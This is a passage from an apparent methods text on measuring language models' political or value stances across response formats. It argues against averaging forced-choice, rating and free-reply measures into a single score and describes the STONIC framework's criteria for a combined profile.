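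"No stable stance detected", "neutral" and "not measured" are different results. A neutral model would score near zero in every wording, split its picks within each order and choose a neutral option when offered one. The table entry should be "not measured" if most replies were refusals or the answer mass was too low for the scores to be meaningful. *STONIC* follows this rule and never replaces missing evidence with a neutral score.

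Sampling more answers to the same prompt wouldn't help with the second model, because the variation comes from the wording. Testing more wordings would give a precise average, but when the prompts produce opposite answers, an average of 0.05 is little help in predicting the reply to any one of them.

### One score or several?

Averaging the measures can reduce error. If four measures have independent errors of equal size, their average has half the error of each. Averaging also gives one number, which is easier to compare across models, and keeps the researcher from picking the measure with the most convenient result.

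But averaging reduces only independent errors. A forced choice and a letter score share a prompt, so including both gives their common bias extra weight. Averaging can also hide a conflict. In the second model above, the bare-token and letter effects average to −0.05, which looks like no change even though the letter score clearly moved. Log-odds also have no limit, so they can outweigh ratings that stop at 1. Dividing each effect by its standard deviation across training runs puts them on a common scale, but it gives more weight to a measure that varies little between runs, whether or not that measure is valid.

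Averaging one measure over both orders of the options cancels letter bias, but there is no similar reason to expect a rating's bias to cancel a letter score's bias when you average the two.

*STONIC* sets three conditions for treating results from different formats as one profile. At least 80% of the answers must be usable in each of its four sets of situations, the effect must be positive in at least three sets, and leaving out any one set must not reverse the effect. No configuration had enough usable data to justify a shared profile. The models' rankings of ten values correlated at a median of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free replies, and 0.50 between choices and free replies. A researcher with one item can apply the third condition to the item's wordings by leaving out each one in turn and checking that the effect keeps its sign.

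Another danger is that a combined score can be very stable even when one of its components is unreliable. The same study calculated an exploratory combined consistency score using five methods of labelling the values in free replies. The methods often disagreed about individual replies, yet the resulting scores ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.966 to 0.988. This was partly because every version of the score contained the same data on ratings and choices.

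A combined score is easier to justify when it is used to make a decision and doesn't claim to measure one underlying thing. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not be related. A company could similarly define an index of political risk that counts forced picks, ratings and free replies, because it wants to limit one-sided answers in all three. It would have to choose the weights before seeing the results and also publish the separate scores, since two models with the same index could need different corrections. For a claim about what fine-tuning did to a model's stance, it is safer to lead with the main measure and show the others beside it.
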